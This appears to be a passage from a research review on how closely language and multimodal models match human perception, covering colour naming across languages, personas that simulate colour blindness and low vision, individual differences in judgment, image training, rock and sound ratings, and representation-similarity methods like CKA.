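In most of these studies, "human perception" means the average answer of English speakers with typical senses. The Lancaster and Glasgow Norms cover English words, and Marjieh and colleagues recruited their pitch and consonant listeners in the United States. This average describes some people badly. *Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 8% of men and 0.5% of women have a colour vision deficiency. In the 93-colour study, GPT-4's answers matched those of the colour-deficient group poorly, which showed that it answers like someone with typical vision by default. But a model is trained on text in many languages and about many kinds of people, so it might give different answers when asked in another language or told to answer as someone else.

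### Colour names in English and Russian

Russian has separate everyday words for lighter blue (*goluboj*) and darker blue (*sinij*). Marjieh and colleagues used such differences between languages to test whether the language of a question changes a model's answer. They showed 330 standard colour chips to 103 British and 51 Russian participants, who chose the best of 15 names for each chip. The models received each chip's hex code and the same 15 names in a prompt written entirely in English or Russian. The researchers took the most common answer for each chip.

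The 15 colour names came from GPT-4, which could have given the model an advantage. But when the participants listed basic colours themselves, 11 of the 15 most common English names and 12 of the 15 most common Russian names were also on GPT-4's list.

Each set of answers sorts the chips into groups, and the adjusted Rand index measures how similar two such groupings are. Suppose that six chips run from light blue to purple. An English speaker calls the first four "blue" and the last two "purple". A Russian speaker calls the first two *goluboj*, the next two *sinij* and the last two *fioletovyj* (violet). The six chips form 15 pairs. Both speakers put the same 3 pairs together and keep the same 8 pairs apart, so they agree on 11 of the 15 pairs, which gives a plain Rand index of 0.73. Groups of these sizes would agree on 0.52 of the pairs on average if the chips fell into them at random.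 The adjusted index subtracts this chance agreement:

(0.73 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.44

Identical groupings score 1 and random ones score about 0. In the example, the speakers agree exactly on where blue ends and purple begins, but splitting blue in two lowers the score to 0.44. The index also ignores the names, so a model that swapped "red" and "green" throughout would get the same score.

| Compared with the online participants | English | Russian |
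|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| People in an earlier laboratory study | 0.73–0.75 | |

GPT-4 matched the British participants less well than the people in the laboratory study did. The real gap is probably larger, because GPT-4 chose from exactly the same colour names as the British participants, while the laboratory study tested American English and either let people name the colours freely or gave them only 11 names. There was no second Russian study to show how high a score to expect in Russian. GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 is less certain in Russian, where their 95% intervals overlap (0.46–0.54 and 0.45–0.52).

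One clear error was that GPT-4 overused "turquoise". It was the model's most common answer for 46 colour chips, about three times as many as the 15 for British participants.

In Russian, GPT-4 separated lighter from darker shades of both blue and purple, as Russian speakers do.

| Most common Russian name | Chips, people | Chips, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| *goluboj* (light blue) | 26 | 33 |
| *sinij* (dark blue) | 29 | 18 |
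| *lilovyj* (lilac) | 18 | 20 |
| *fioletovyj* (violet) | 32 | 27 |

GPT-4 classed 51 chips as light or dark blue, close to the 55 for people. But it called 65% of its blue chips light blue, compared with 47% for people. GPT-3.5 also distinguished light from dark blue, which suggests that a model can learn the distinction from text alone.

These counts show that GPT-4 uses the Russian categories, but they don't measure how much answering in Russian improves its match with Russian speakers. The researchers could measure this by also scoring its English answers against the Russian participants' answers and its Russian answers against the British participants'. If the language of the prompt matters as they suggest, both scores should be lower than the scores for matching languages.

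In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) found that newer models, like GPT-4, name colours less well from CIELAB coordinates than from hex codes. Of the 39 models they tested, even the best, including Google's Gemini 2.0, struggled to match English colour names when given CIELAB coordinates. They conclude that models represent colour differently from people.

Unfamiliar notation seems a more likely explanation, since a model could have learned human-like categories and still be unable to convert the coordinates. Marjieh and colleagues suggest telling the model to convert them to hex codes first. If that restored its performance, the conversion would be the problem.

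Models may match speakers of other languages less well than speakers of English and Russian. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 957 colours to six small open models and let them answer freely in ten languages. All the models shared 21 colour names in English and 22 in Chinese, but only 13 in Spanish and six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. The researchers attribute the differences to uneven training data. However, a single model with poor French is enough to shrink the shared French list, and the researchers did not compare the answers with those of French speakers. Their counts therefore show that the number of shared names varies by language, but not that the models match speakers of some languages badly.

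### Does language change the colour or only its name?

Marjieh and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between GPT-4's English and Russian answers. One is that language changes the underlying representation of colour, so a Russian prompt pushes light and dark blue further apart. The other is that the representation stays the same and each language divides it up differently.

Experiments with people give the first explanation some support. In one study, Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when one was *goluboj* and the other *sinij* than when both had the same name. English speakers who saw the same colours showed no such advantage. A language model's answers don't provide a comparable measure of reaction time.

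The second explanation has the support of a theory that treats colour words as a compromise between simplicity and precision. A speaker has a colour in mind and chooses a word, and a listener uses the word to guess the colour. More words make the guess more accurate, but they also make the vocabulary more complex. According to the theory, efficient languages minimise

I(M;W) − β I(W;U)

Here I(M;W) is the complexity, the number of bits the word W carries about the speaker's mental impression M. I(W;U) is the accuracy, the amount of information W carries about the actual colour U, and β sets the weight given to accuracy. Different values of β give vocabularies of different sizes for the same colour space. Imel and Zaslavsky explain that the colour vocabularies of many languages come close to the best possible compromise between complexity and accuracy. Russian and English can therefore divide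 blue differently even if their speakers see it the same way.

Imel and Zaslavsky also tested whether models develop efficient vocabularies when they have no existing language to copy. They assigned made-up words such as "tovo" and "feglu" to the 330 chips at random. They then gave a model some of the chips as lists of three numbers, each with its word, and asked it to name all 330, without mentioning that the numbers described colours. A sample of its answers became the examples for the next round, much as one generation learns words from the last.

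Over several rounds, random vocabularies became more efficient and more like those of real languages. Gemini 2.0 produced vocabularies ranging from simple to complex, as human languages do, while the other three models tested ended up with simple ones. Gemini's vocabularies were also more efficient than those of a comparison program that learned by simple clustering. Still, any learner that gives similar numbers the same word would drift towards compact groups, which might explain part of the result.

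This makes the second explanation sufficient but doesn't rule out the first, because a slight stretching of blue in Russian would barely affect efficiency. The naming task can't distinguish them because it only collects names. A better test would collect similarity ratings in both languages and check whether models rate two blues on either side of the *goluboj*–*sinij* boundary as less alike when the question is in Russian. Researchers can also compare hidden states for colour words across languages, as *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* does.

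### Answering as someone with different senses

A researcher can ask a model to answer as a particular kind of person by adding a persona to the prompt, such as "You have low vision". If this worked, designers could check whether a colour-blind person can read a map without recruiting one.

Hayashi and colleagues tested whether models could answer as people with different types of colour vision. They used 25 plates from the Ishihara test, in which people with different types of colour vision read different numbers in the same pattern of dots. All six models tested could explain what colour blindness was. When given a persona with typical vision, GPT-4o gave the right number for 19 of the 21 plates on which people with typical vision see a number. With a red-blind persona, it gave the right number for only 4 of 17 plates, and with a green-blind persona for only 1, a plate that everyone reads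 as 12. With the same prompt, no other model got more than 2 of the 17 right for either type of colour blindness. The models mostly kept reporting what someone with typical vision would see, or gave numbers that fitted neither kind of vision.

More recent models do change their answers. In *Telling Is Not Seeing*, Chen (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Sol on the Farnsworth D-15 test, in which people arrange 15 coloured caps in order of hue. People with typical vision arrange them in a smooth circle. Colour-blind people confuse hues from different parts of the circle, so their order jumps across it. The direction of the jumps shows whether they are red-blind, green-blind or blue-blind.

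Each model arranged 20 random layouts of the caps for each of the three types of colour blindness. Chen used published scores for 39 colour-blind people to find the typical direction of the jumps for each type, and counted an answer as correct if its jumps went in that direction.

| Method | Correct out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 with a persona | 44 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with a persona | 37 |
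| GPT-6 Sol with a persona | 13 |
| All three models without a persona | 0 |
| Textbook order for the named type | 60 |
| Green-blind order for every type | 20 |
| Colours altered to simulate each type, no persona | 54–59 |

The persona had an effect, since without one the models arranged the caps as people with typical vision do. But the models did worse than a simple rule that arranges the caps along the one colour direction that people with each type of colour blindness can still see. Claude and Gemini got all 20 green-blind layouts right and most of the blue-blind ones. Claude got only 7 red-blind layouts right and Gemini only 2, because they usually gave the green-blind order. They seem to have learned one common pattern of colour blindness well and applied it too widely.

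The textbook rule had an advantage, because the test measures only the direction of the jumps and the rule reproduces that direction by design. A real person's order is less regular, and Chen had no individual orders to compare with. The result for altered colours is more informative, because it shows that the models could arrange the caps as a colour-blind person would once the image no longer contained the differences that person can't see. But the software that altered the colours determined what to remove, so this isn't evidence that the models understood colour blindness.

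Chen found a similar limit with reading. The personas described 56 real people with low vision, giving each person's diagnosis, contrast sensitivity and the smallest letters they could read on an eye chart. The models then copied out sentences of stated print sizes from images that were always legible, so only the persona could make a model fail. Chen compared the smallest print the models could copy with the smallest the person could read.

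Gemini stopped within one chart line of the stated letter size for 50 of the 56 people. But some people, especially those with damage to the centre of the retina, can recognise single letters and still fail to read sentences of the same size. No model predicted people's reading limits better than assuming that they could read sentences as small as their smallest letters. The persona contained enough information to do better, since a simple regression on the same three facts partly predicted who read worse than their letter score suggested (a correlation of 0.38). None of the models reliably predicted this.

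Models can estimate how a sensory limit affects people without answering as if they had that limit, and this gap was widest for blur. Chen showed 14 models clear photographs and asked them to answer as a person whose eyesight matched a certain level of blur. At the strongest level, where people who saw blurred photographs could only guess, the models still named between 84% and 98% of the objects. Blurring the photographs themselves lowered every model's accuracy, and for seven models the drop was about as large as people's. When Chen asked the three leading models to estimate people's accuracy at each level, the estimated drop was 80% to 98% of the real one.

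For visual illusions, such as two equal lines that look different in length, the models' estimates of how people would answer were also closer to human judgments than the models' own answers were. In their own answers, the three leading models showed between 1% and 20% of the effect that illusions had on 256 people. When they estimated how many adults would choose each answer, they showed between 65% and 85% of it. Giving the models the persona of a young adult raised the effect in Gemini's own answers from 20% to 84% but hardly changed the other two models' answers. A persona can therefore bring out, in at least some models, a human error that the model can already predict.

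Chen used short personas and some very small groups, including four blue-blind people and four people in the blur experiment. Longer personas might work better. An estimate of how many people will struggle may be more useful to a designer than a persona, but it gives one figure for a whole group and can be badly wrong. For example, Opus and Gemini overestimated one weak illusion by a factor of four to five.

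### The spread between individuals

Averaging people's answers can hide how a minority perceives something, even when the sample includes that minority. In the colour-naming study, five British and two Russian participants failed a colour-blindness test, and the majority's answer for each chip reveals little about what those seven people saw. Marjieh and colleagues kept them in the sample because removing them and everyone who had left early gave almost the same groupings (0.92 for English and 0.97 for Russian on the adjusted Rand index).

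Disagreement about taste is widespread. *TasteBench* (2026) reports on 627 untrained tasters who rated food products. A typical taster's preference between two products matched the rest of the panel's ranking 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At least a quarter of the tasters did no better than guessing. The panel's average was much more stable, with a split-half reliability of 0.825. The models tested predicted that average about as well as small panels of people did.

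This spread is harder for language models to reproduce than the average. In Ogg et al. (2024), GPT-4 came closest to people's similarity ratings among OpenAI's models, but the differences between individuals were hard to reproduce. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that, in 162 models that match images with words, the range of colours a model treated as plausible for a word did not match the range people chose. This test compares one model's uncertainty with disagreement between people, so a model could get the range right without representing any individual.

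Using different models to represent different people doesn't reproduce human variation either. *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 models on a word-production task and found that neither any single model nor the models combined covered the full human range. Many models still produced about as many words as people did on average. The task didn't involve sensory judgments, but the result suggests that matching the human average is poor evidence of matching human variation.

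Giving models the personas of individual viewers made little difference in the most detailed test of individuals, which concerned subtitles. Chen used data from about 90 viewers, including native speakers of three languages and people who were deaf or hard of hearing. In one task, viewers chose between two ways of splitting a subtitle across two lines. Some chose the version that kept phrases together in 23% of cases, and others chose it in every case. Each viewer's persona stated their age, gender, hearing and languages. For both Gemini and Sol, the spread among the personas was 8 to 20 times smaller than the spread among the real viewers, and Opus's personas all made the same choice every time.

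The personas may have lacked the necessary information, because the stated facts did not predict which viewers preferred which split. This does not explain why the models also failed to reproduce a larger difference between groups. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of the 27 English viewers. Every persona preferred two lines, which matched the deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers but not the divided English group.

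Examples of a person's own answers worked better. When the models saw ten of a viewer's choices, they predicted the other 20 correctly 72% to 76% of the time, and Gemini and Opus reproduced the spread of the human answers. A simple predictor using the same ten choices was right 74% of the time. Adding the persona to the examples did not improve the models' predictions.

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reports that a few answers can also reveal someone's taste in faces and art. Higashi used data from about 20,000 people to train a statistical model that predicts each person's later ratings from earlier ones. For facial attractiveness, using 20 of a person's ratings raised the correlation between the predictions and their remaining ratings from 0.590 to 0.622. The gain for artworks was about three times as large. People mostly agreed on what made a face attractive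 but differed in how much each feature mattered. With art, some people preferred abstract works while the average favoured figurative ones, so the average wrongly predicted which kind they would prefer.

The same method produced no detectable gain for the pleasantness of smells. It may have missed stable personal preferences, because the smell data came from only 55 people and the chemical descriptions of the molecules were weak predictors of how they smell. Asking the same people to rate the same smells twice would show how much of their disagreement is stable, and so how much of it a model could at most predict.

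## Whether showing the model the stimulus helps

Images could bring a model's judgments closer to people's in two ways. Training on images might improve how it handles words and codes, even when it receives no picture. Seeing the stimulus might also give it more information than a written description does. Comparing a text-only model given a code with a multimodal model given a picture cannot separate the two effects.

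### Training on images

All four models that Xu and colleagues tested rated words from text alone. GPT-4 and Gemini had been trained on images, but their predecessors, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, had not. If that training helped, the newer models should have improved most on the scales most closely tied to sight.

The researchers measured how visual each of the 18 scales was by correlating people's ratings on it with people's ratings for sight, ignoring the sign. Sight scored 1 and taste scored 0.01. They then calculated how much better GPT-4's ratings matched people's than GPT-3.5's did on each scale, using a transformation that stretches differences between high correlations. A scale's visual score explained 70% of the variance in these gains. The correlation with people rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on concreteness, but only from 0.62 to 0.63 on dominance, or how much control a word makes people feel.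 For Gemini's gains over PaLM, the visual score explained 26% of the variance.

Xu and colleagues conclude that visual input was a major factor in GPT-4's improvement. But the models in each pair also differ in size, training text and later fine-tuning, and the companies have published few details. A larger model trained on better text might also improve most on concrete, visible things. Results from the text-only DeepSeek-V3 suggest that better text training may be enough.

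The comparison with individual people also fits the visual explanation poorly. Measured in standard deviations, GPT-4 closed more of GPT-3.5's gap on taste (2.7) than on sight (1.9), though pictures should teach a model little about taste. This ranking isn't precise, because standard deviations differ between scales, but it shows that the link with sight depends partly on how researchers measure the gain. The regression also has only 18 points, and sight strongly influences the fitted line because its value of 1 is far from that of the next most visual scale, 0.69.

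Comparing matched pairs of models is a better test. Developers often build a multimodal model by connecting a finished text-only model to a vision encoder, a network that turns an image into lists of numbers, and then training the combination further. Researchers can give the same written questions to the original text-only model and the multimodal model built from it.

*Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* compared several language models with image-trained counterparts. One test used 349 sets of three words, such as "salty", "brackish" and "flavorless", and checked whether a model represented the first word as closer to its synonym than to its opposite. Mistral 7B was right for 67.1% of the sets and its image-trained version for 66.8%. BERT, an older model, scored 72.2%, and its image-trained counterpart scored 64.2%.

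However, this test measures sensory knowledge only roughly. Models often placed "sugarless" closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened", apparently because the words look alike, and "dry" closer to "wet" than to the rare word "waterless". Opposites also tend to appear in similar sentences. A model could therefore contain accurate information about how "dry" feels to people and still fail the test.

The second test had 1,400 multiple-choice questions, such as which fruit has the roughest skin or whether frying fish is louder than steaming it.

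| Text-only model | Visual questions, before and after image training | Other senses, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 32.6% → 35.3% | 52.4% → 57.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.4% → 35.9% | 71.9% → 70.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 39.9% → 41.7% | 73.1% → 74.3% |
| Qwen2 72B | 52.8% → 54.5% | 86.3% → 87.5% |

The average gain over all questions was 2.3 percentage points, which the researchers describe as no clear advantage. The gain was larger for visual questions (2.7 points) than for the other senses (1.4), and all four models improved on the visual ones. The direction fits Xu and colleagues' explanation, but the effect is small.

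Many of the visual questions concern geometry, such as which way an opening in the number 7 faces after a rotation, and models did worst on these. The question writers also chose the expected answers themselves rather than surveying what people perceive. People chose the expected answer to only 66% of the questions about colour attributes, such as how burgundy differs in hue from red. After fine-tuning on other questions from the set, GPT-4o-mini got all the colour-attribute questions in a small test sample right. On these questions, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement with people.

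A model that learns to use images may still not learn to visualize what it reads. Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A failure of Imagination*, tested this with computer code that draws rectangles and trapeziums. The code lists the coordinates of each line in a random order, and the model has to count the shapes of each type. Both types have four sides, so the model has to work out the angles to tell them apart. Qwen2.5 and Mistral models did no better on the code after image training, but the image-trained versions did far better when they saw the drawing.

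Singh and colleagues then trained a model to produce, from the code alone, the internal states it would have had from seeing the drawing. The model got better at counting shapes from code, though the training never included the counting question. So a model with ordinary image training seems to have useful visual information that it doesn't use when the input is text. But counting shapes is a reasoning task, and hex codes may need much less of this reconstruction.

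An average over many words could also hide a benefit for the most visual ones. *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026) compared matched image-trained and text-only models with brain scans of people reading, and gave the models only the text. As sentences became more visual, the image-trained models' match to brain activity improved relative to that of the text-only models. Brain activity during reading is only indirect evidence about sensory judgments, and the paper describes the results of earlier brain comparisons as mixed. Still, the result is a reason to test whether image training helps with words chosen for how visual they are.

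### Colours and concepts

People associate colours with abstract ideas as well as with objects. *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on 70 concepts, from "carrot" and "bird" to "justice" and "sleeping". Groups of about 50 American students had rated how strongly they associated each concept with each of 71 colours. For each concept, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' and the students' associations across the 71 colours, then averaged the correlations over all the concepts.

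| Model | How it received the colour | Average correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Hex code, one answer | 0.71 |
| GPT-4 | Hex code, average of ten answers | 0.73 |
| GPT-4V | Picture of the colour | 0.76 |
| GPT-4V | Picture and hex code | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B | Hex code | 0.37–0.39 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | Picture and hex code | 0.50 |

GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.93, which limits how much of their variance any model could explain. GPT-4V with both inputs accounted for roughly 70% of that explainable variance, and GPT-4 with one answer per code accounted for just over half.

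Pictures alone gave no reliable improvement over averaging ten answers based on hex codes. Similarly, GPT-4's earlier ratings of colour similarity were no closer to people's with pictures than with codes. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the better result with both inputs to pictures and codes complementing each other. But they never gave GPT-4V the codes alone, so their results don't show whether adding pictures to codes helped. GPT-4V's advantage over GPT-4 could come from other differences between the two versions. The only comparison within one model shows that adding codes to pictures helped.

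The Qwen3 comparison has a similar gap. The two models are closely matched in size and design, but the multimodal one was both trained on images and given pictures to judge. Giving it only the codes would show how much of the gain came from training on images.

A method that used pictures without language matched people less well than GPT-4V did. It estimated colour associations from the colours in Google Images results, and its estimates had an average correlation of 0.57 with people's over the same 70 concepts. For "grape", the correlation was 0.17, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4V with both inputs. GPT-4V's lead was about as large for concrete concepts, so abstract concepts weren't the main reason for it.

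How well GPT-4's ratings matched people's depended mostly on whether a concept had a few strong colours. "Carrot" does, but "bird" could be almost any colour, and people also agreed less with one another about concepts like "bird". Once the researchers accounted for how strongly a concept was tied to a few colours, whether it was concrete or abstract made no detectable difference. GPT-4V rated the association between "beside" and every colour as zero, so the researchers left that concept out of the model's averages.

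GPT-4V's ratings were still useful for choosing chart colours. The researchers used them to choose four colours for four concepts, then asked 93 students to match the concepts to coloured bars without a legend. The students gave the intended answer 81% of the time, compared with 66% in an earlier study that used human ratings to choose the colours. The earlier study took place online in spring 2020, when participants may have been less attentive, so the gap isn't good evidence that GPT-4V's ratings work better than people's.

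A poor match with people's judgments of colour pictures could arise in the vision encoder or in the language model that receives its output. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) tested encoders alone to see which colours they represent as nearly the same. Several partly reproduced the regions within which people can't tell colours apart, but the regions' sizes and boundaries often differed from people's. Some fine colour distinctions may therefore already be wrong in the encoder's output.

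The language model also affects which colour names a model uses. Gomez-Villa and colleagues compared four sizes of InternVL that have the same type of encoder and training method but different language models. The preferred colour names changed noticeably with size, so two models could name a colour differently even when they receive much the same visual information.

### Rating photographs of rocks

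No short code describes the texture of a rock as completely as a hex code specifies a colour. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans*, asked whether multimodal models could replace the people who rate photographs of rocks. They used the 360 photographs described earlier, which 20 people had rated from 1 to 9 on each of ten qualities.

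The researchers gave the photographs to GPT-4, GPT-4o and three Claude 3 models, with almost the same instructions people had received. GPT-4o did best overall. The table shows its results when it was given no example pictures.

| Quality | One person with the average of 19 others | GPT-4o with the average of all 20 | Ten people with ten others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light or dark | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
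| Fine or coarse grain | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Dull or shiny | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Strength of colour | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Fragments in a fine background | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Red or green | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
| Shell-like fracture | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Very coarse crystals | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Smooth or rough | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.93 |
| Disorganised or organised | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.89 |

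GPT-4o predicted the average rating better than a typical person did on seven of the ten qualities, but worse than a group of ten people did on all ten. When the last column is corrected with the Spearman–Brown formula, GPT-4o accounted for about 80% of the explainable variance in lightness but only about 40% in organisation.

To explain the weak result on organisation, Dickson and colleagues examined the rocks that the models had misjudged most. People seemed to judge the pattern of the whole rock, whereas GPT-4 gave high ratings when small parts of it were orderly. Explaining this to the model in the prompt didn't help, and neither did showing it nine example rocks that spanned the scale.

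In the main test, the researchers also tried showing the models three example pictures per quality, with low, medium and high values. These hardly changed GPT-4o's results but often helped the weaker models. Claude 3 Haiku's correlation for grain size rose from −0.02 to 0.53, which suggests that it had misinterpreted the question or the scale. Taking an average of GPT-4o's possible answers, weighted by their probabilities, gave small, fairly consistent gains, and raised the correlation for organisation from 0.61 to 0.67. All five models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may not share these weaknesses.

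The high scores don't show how much the models relied on the picture. A model that recognised a rock as obsidian could recall that obsidian is dark and shiny. The researchers could test this by giving the model only the name of the rock type. If the model agreed more closely with people when it was given the photograph, the improvement would have to come from that particular rock's appearance.

Asking a model how similar two rocks look is a different test, because the answer depends on how much weight the model gives each quality. Sanders and colleagues built eight-dimensional maps from such ratings and rotated them to fit the human map. They also built maps from the internal representations of CLIP and ResNet-50, two networks that don't answer questions. ResNet-50 was trained only to classify images.

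To test whether the maps could predict behaviour, they used data from people who had learned to sort 120 rocks into ten geological types. In the theory they applied, people compare a rock with the remembered examples of each type. The chance of choosing type J for rock i is roughly

P(J | i) = Σ s_ij for examples j of type J / Σ s_ik for all examples k

where s_ij = e^(−c·d_ij), d_ij is the distance between two rocks on the map, and c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The full version also allows for guessing and for how consistently people choose the most similar type.

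| Source of the map | Average match with human dimensions | Match on red–green hue | Variance in people's sorting explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| People's similarity ratings | | | 83.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.76 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.69 | 0.52 | 74.4% |
| CLIP | 0.65 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 55.0% |

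Only GPT-4o and Llama 4 beat the human map, which had few ratings per pair. Llama 4 lost its advantage when the researchers added human ratings of five more qualities to the theory and weighted each dimension separately. GPT-4o's map then explained 92.8% of the variance, the human map 92.1% and Llama 4's 91.8%.

Qwen2.5-VL matched the human dimensions best on average but predicted people's sorting much less well than GPT-4o did. To predict sorting well, a model evidently must weight the dimensions suitably and place individual rocks accurately, as well as get each dimension roughly right.

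A similarity map can hide a feature that a model perceives but gives little weight. GPT-4o's direct ratings of how red or green each rock was had a correlation of 0.84 with people's, but the match for hue on its similarity map was only 0.32. When Sanders and colleagues allowed the map ten dimensions instead of eight, the match rose to 0.80, a far larger increase than two extra dimensions would produce by chance with 360 rocks. GPT-4o could evidently tell how red a rock was, but it seems to have given hue less weight than people did when judging overall similarity.

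Rocks were therefore a fairly favourable test of showing models the stimulus. Models agreed much less with people about food photographs, which don't directly show taste, smell or sound.

### Recordings

Tsai and colleagues provide the closest comparison for sound. The speech models they tested did poorly at judging how rounded or pointed invented words sounded. Four of the eight models also accept images, and the researchers showed those models 90 abstract shapes and asked them to rate the shapes on the same two scales, which people had also used.

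| Model | Correlation with people, spoken words | Correlation with people, shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Reliability of human ratings | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The models could use the scales as people do, so the form of the question doesn't explain the poor results for words. The models also matched people on how the shapes related to one another, with RSA scores of 0.81 to 0.86, compared with no more than 0.10 for the words.

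The two tasks aren't equally hard, though, because a shape is literally rounded or pointed, while calling a sound rounded is closer to a metaphor. So the results don't show that these models are worse with audio than with images in general. The researchers also never gave the models the same 536 words in writing, so the results can't show whether the recordings helped or the models would have done as well from the spelling.

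Access to the sound could also make a model more accurate without making it more like people. Some sequences of tones seem to rise forever, although the notes keep returning to where they began. A model that measured the frequencies perfectly might not report this illusion, so *Auditory Illusion Benchmark for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) checks both whether a model is right and whether it gives the most common human answer. The benchmark's human answers come from 20 people with absolute pitch, who can name a note without a reference. The researchers chose them so that mistakes in naming notes wouldn't look like illusions, but most listeners lack this ability and might answer differently.

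## Measuring sensory structure inside the model

With an open model, researchers can skip the ratings and check whether the hidden states the model computes while producing an answer arrange colours or tones as people do. A model's odd use of rating scales then doesn't distort the comparison. But researchers have to choose which of many thousands of numbers to compare and how to compare them, and these choices affect the result a good deal.

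### From a prompt to a score for each layer

In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra gave four small open models a short text for each stimulus, such as "The description of color given as #9B081A". For tones, the text gave a frequency in hertz, and for tastes it named the substance. At each layer, they kept only the last token's hidden state and calculated the cosine distance between the hidden states of every two stimuli. They then compared each layer's dissimilarity matrix with the human matrix, which gave one score per layer. A model with 32 layers has 33 scores because the embeddings it starts from, often called layer 0, are also scored.

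The choice of token matters most at the first and last layers. At layer 0, a token's state depends on that token alone. Every tone prompt ends in "Hz", so all tones start with the same state and differ only once later layers add information from the number. Some of the rise in structure therefore comes from the method. The last layer predicts the next token, which may well be "is" for every colour, so a fall in structure there is not surprising. The model hasn't necessarily lost the information, because it can still use the earlier layers when it writes later tokens.

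Other researchers average the states of all the tokens. At layer 0, this average reflects only which tokens the text contains, in any order.

In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) measured how much such choices matter for single words. They used ten models and 58 properties of words, including how strongly people experience them through each sense. At every layer, they fitted a regression that predicted the human values from the hidden states, and subtracted the score it got when they shuffled the values. They presented each word alone, in a fixed question about its meaning, and in 50 sentences from the web, averaging over the sentences. Putting words in sentences improved the predictions and reduced the differences between layers, while predictions from words alone tended to peak at later layers. The extraction method made about as much difference as the choice of model.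 With every method, the last layer was never the best for any property in any model.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether two tables of similarities are high and low in the same places. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to compare layers and networks, whose hidden states may have different numbers of values.

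The calculation starts with a table K, which gives the similarity of every two items in one system, and a table L for the same items in the other. From each entry, subtract the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the average of the whole table. If K̄ and L̄ are the resulting tables,

CKA = Σ K̄_ij L̄_ij / √(Σ K̄_ij² × Σ L̄_ij²)

where the sums run over all i and j. The score is 1 if the two centred tables are the same apart from their scale. Rotating all the hidden states together, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves it unchanged.

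The formula is much like Pearson correlation, which RSA often uses, with two differences. The centring removes any general tendency of an item to be similar to everything else. The tables also include each item's similarity to itself, which is perfect in both systems and so raises the score. In the earlier four-colour example, swapping red and orange gave a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with people. CKA gives 0.97 if similarity is taken as 1 minus dissimilarity.

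Researchers also have to turn distances into similarities. A common choice is

K_ij = e^(−d_ij² / 2σ²)

with σ set to the median distance d. Two colours at the median distance then have a similarity of 0.61, two at half that distance 0.88, and two at three times that distance only 0.01. The score therefore depends heavily on which colours are close together and hardly at all on differences among those that are very far apart.

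Self-similarity also helps to explain the inflated CKA scores mentioned earlier, which arise when hidden states have many dimensions and there are few items. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated items tend to be about equally far apart, so the table shows little except each item's match with itself. Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the items many times, treating a high percentile of the shuffled scores as the new zero, and rescaling so that a perfect match still scores 1.

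### Colour words in the models of 2021

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three text-only models that predate chatbots. Their human data came from 51 American English speakers who had named 330 colour chips. The researchers took the 18 most common names and placed each at the average CIELAB position of the chips that speakers had given that name. They averaged each name's hidden states over hundreds of sentences such as "I have a red skirt".

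They compared the two arrangements with Kendall's τ. In the best layers, BERT scored 0.24 and ELECTRA 0.23. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes the match as modest but statistically significant, which seems fair. Larger versions of BERT did better than smaller ones, which scored as low as 0.08. But fastText, a much simpler system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also scored 0.23. Most of what these models captured about colour could therefore be learned from the words that appear near colour words, without many layers of processing.

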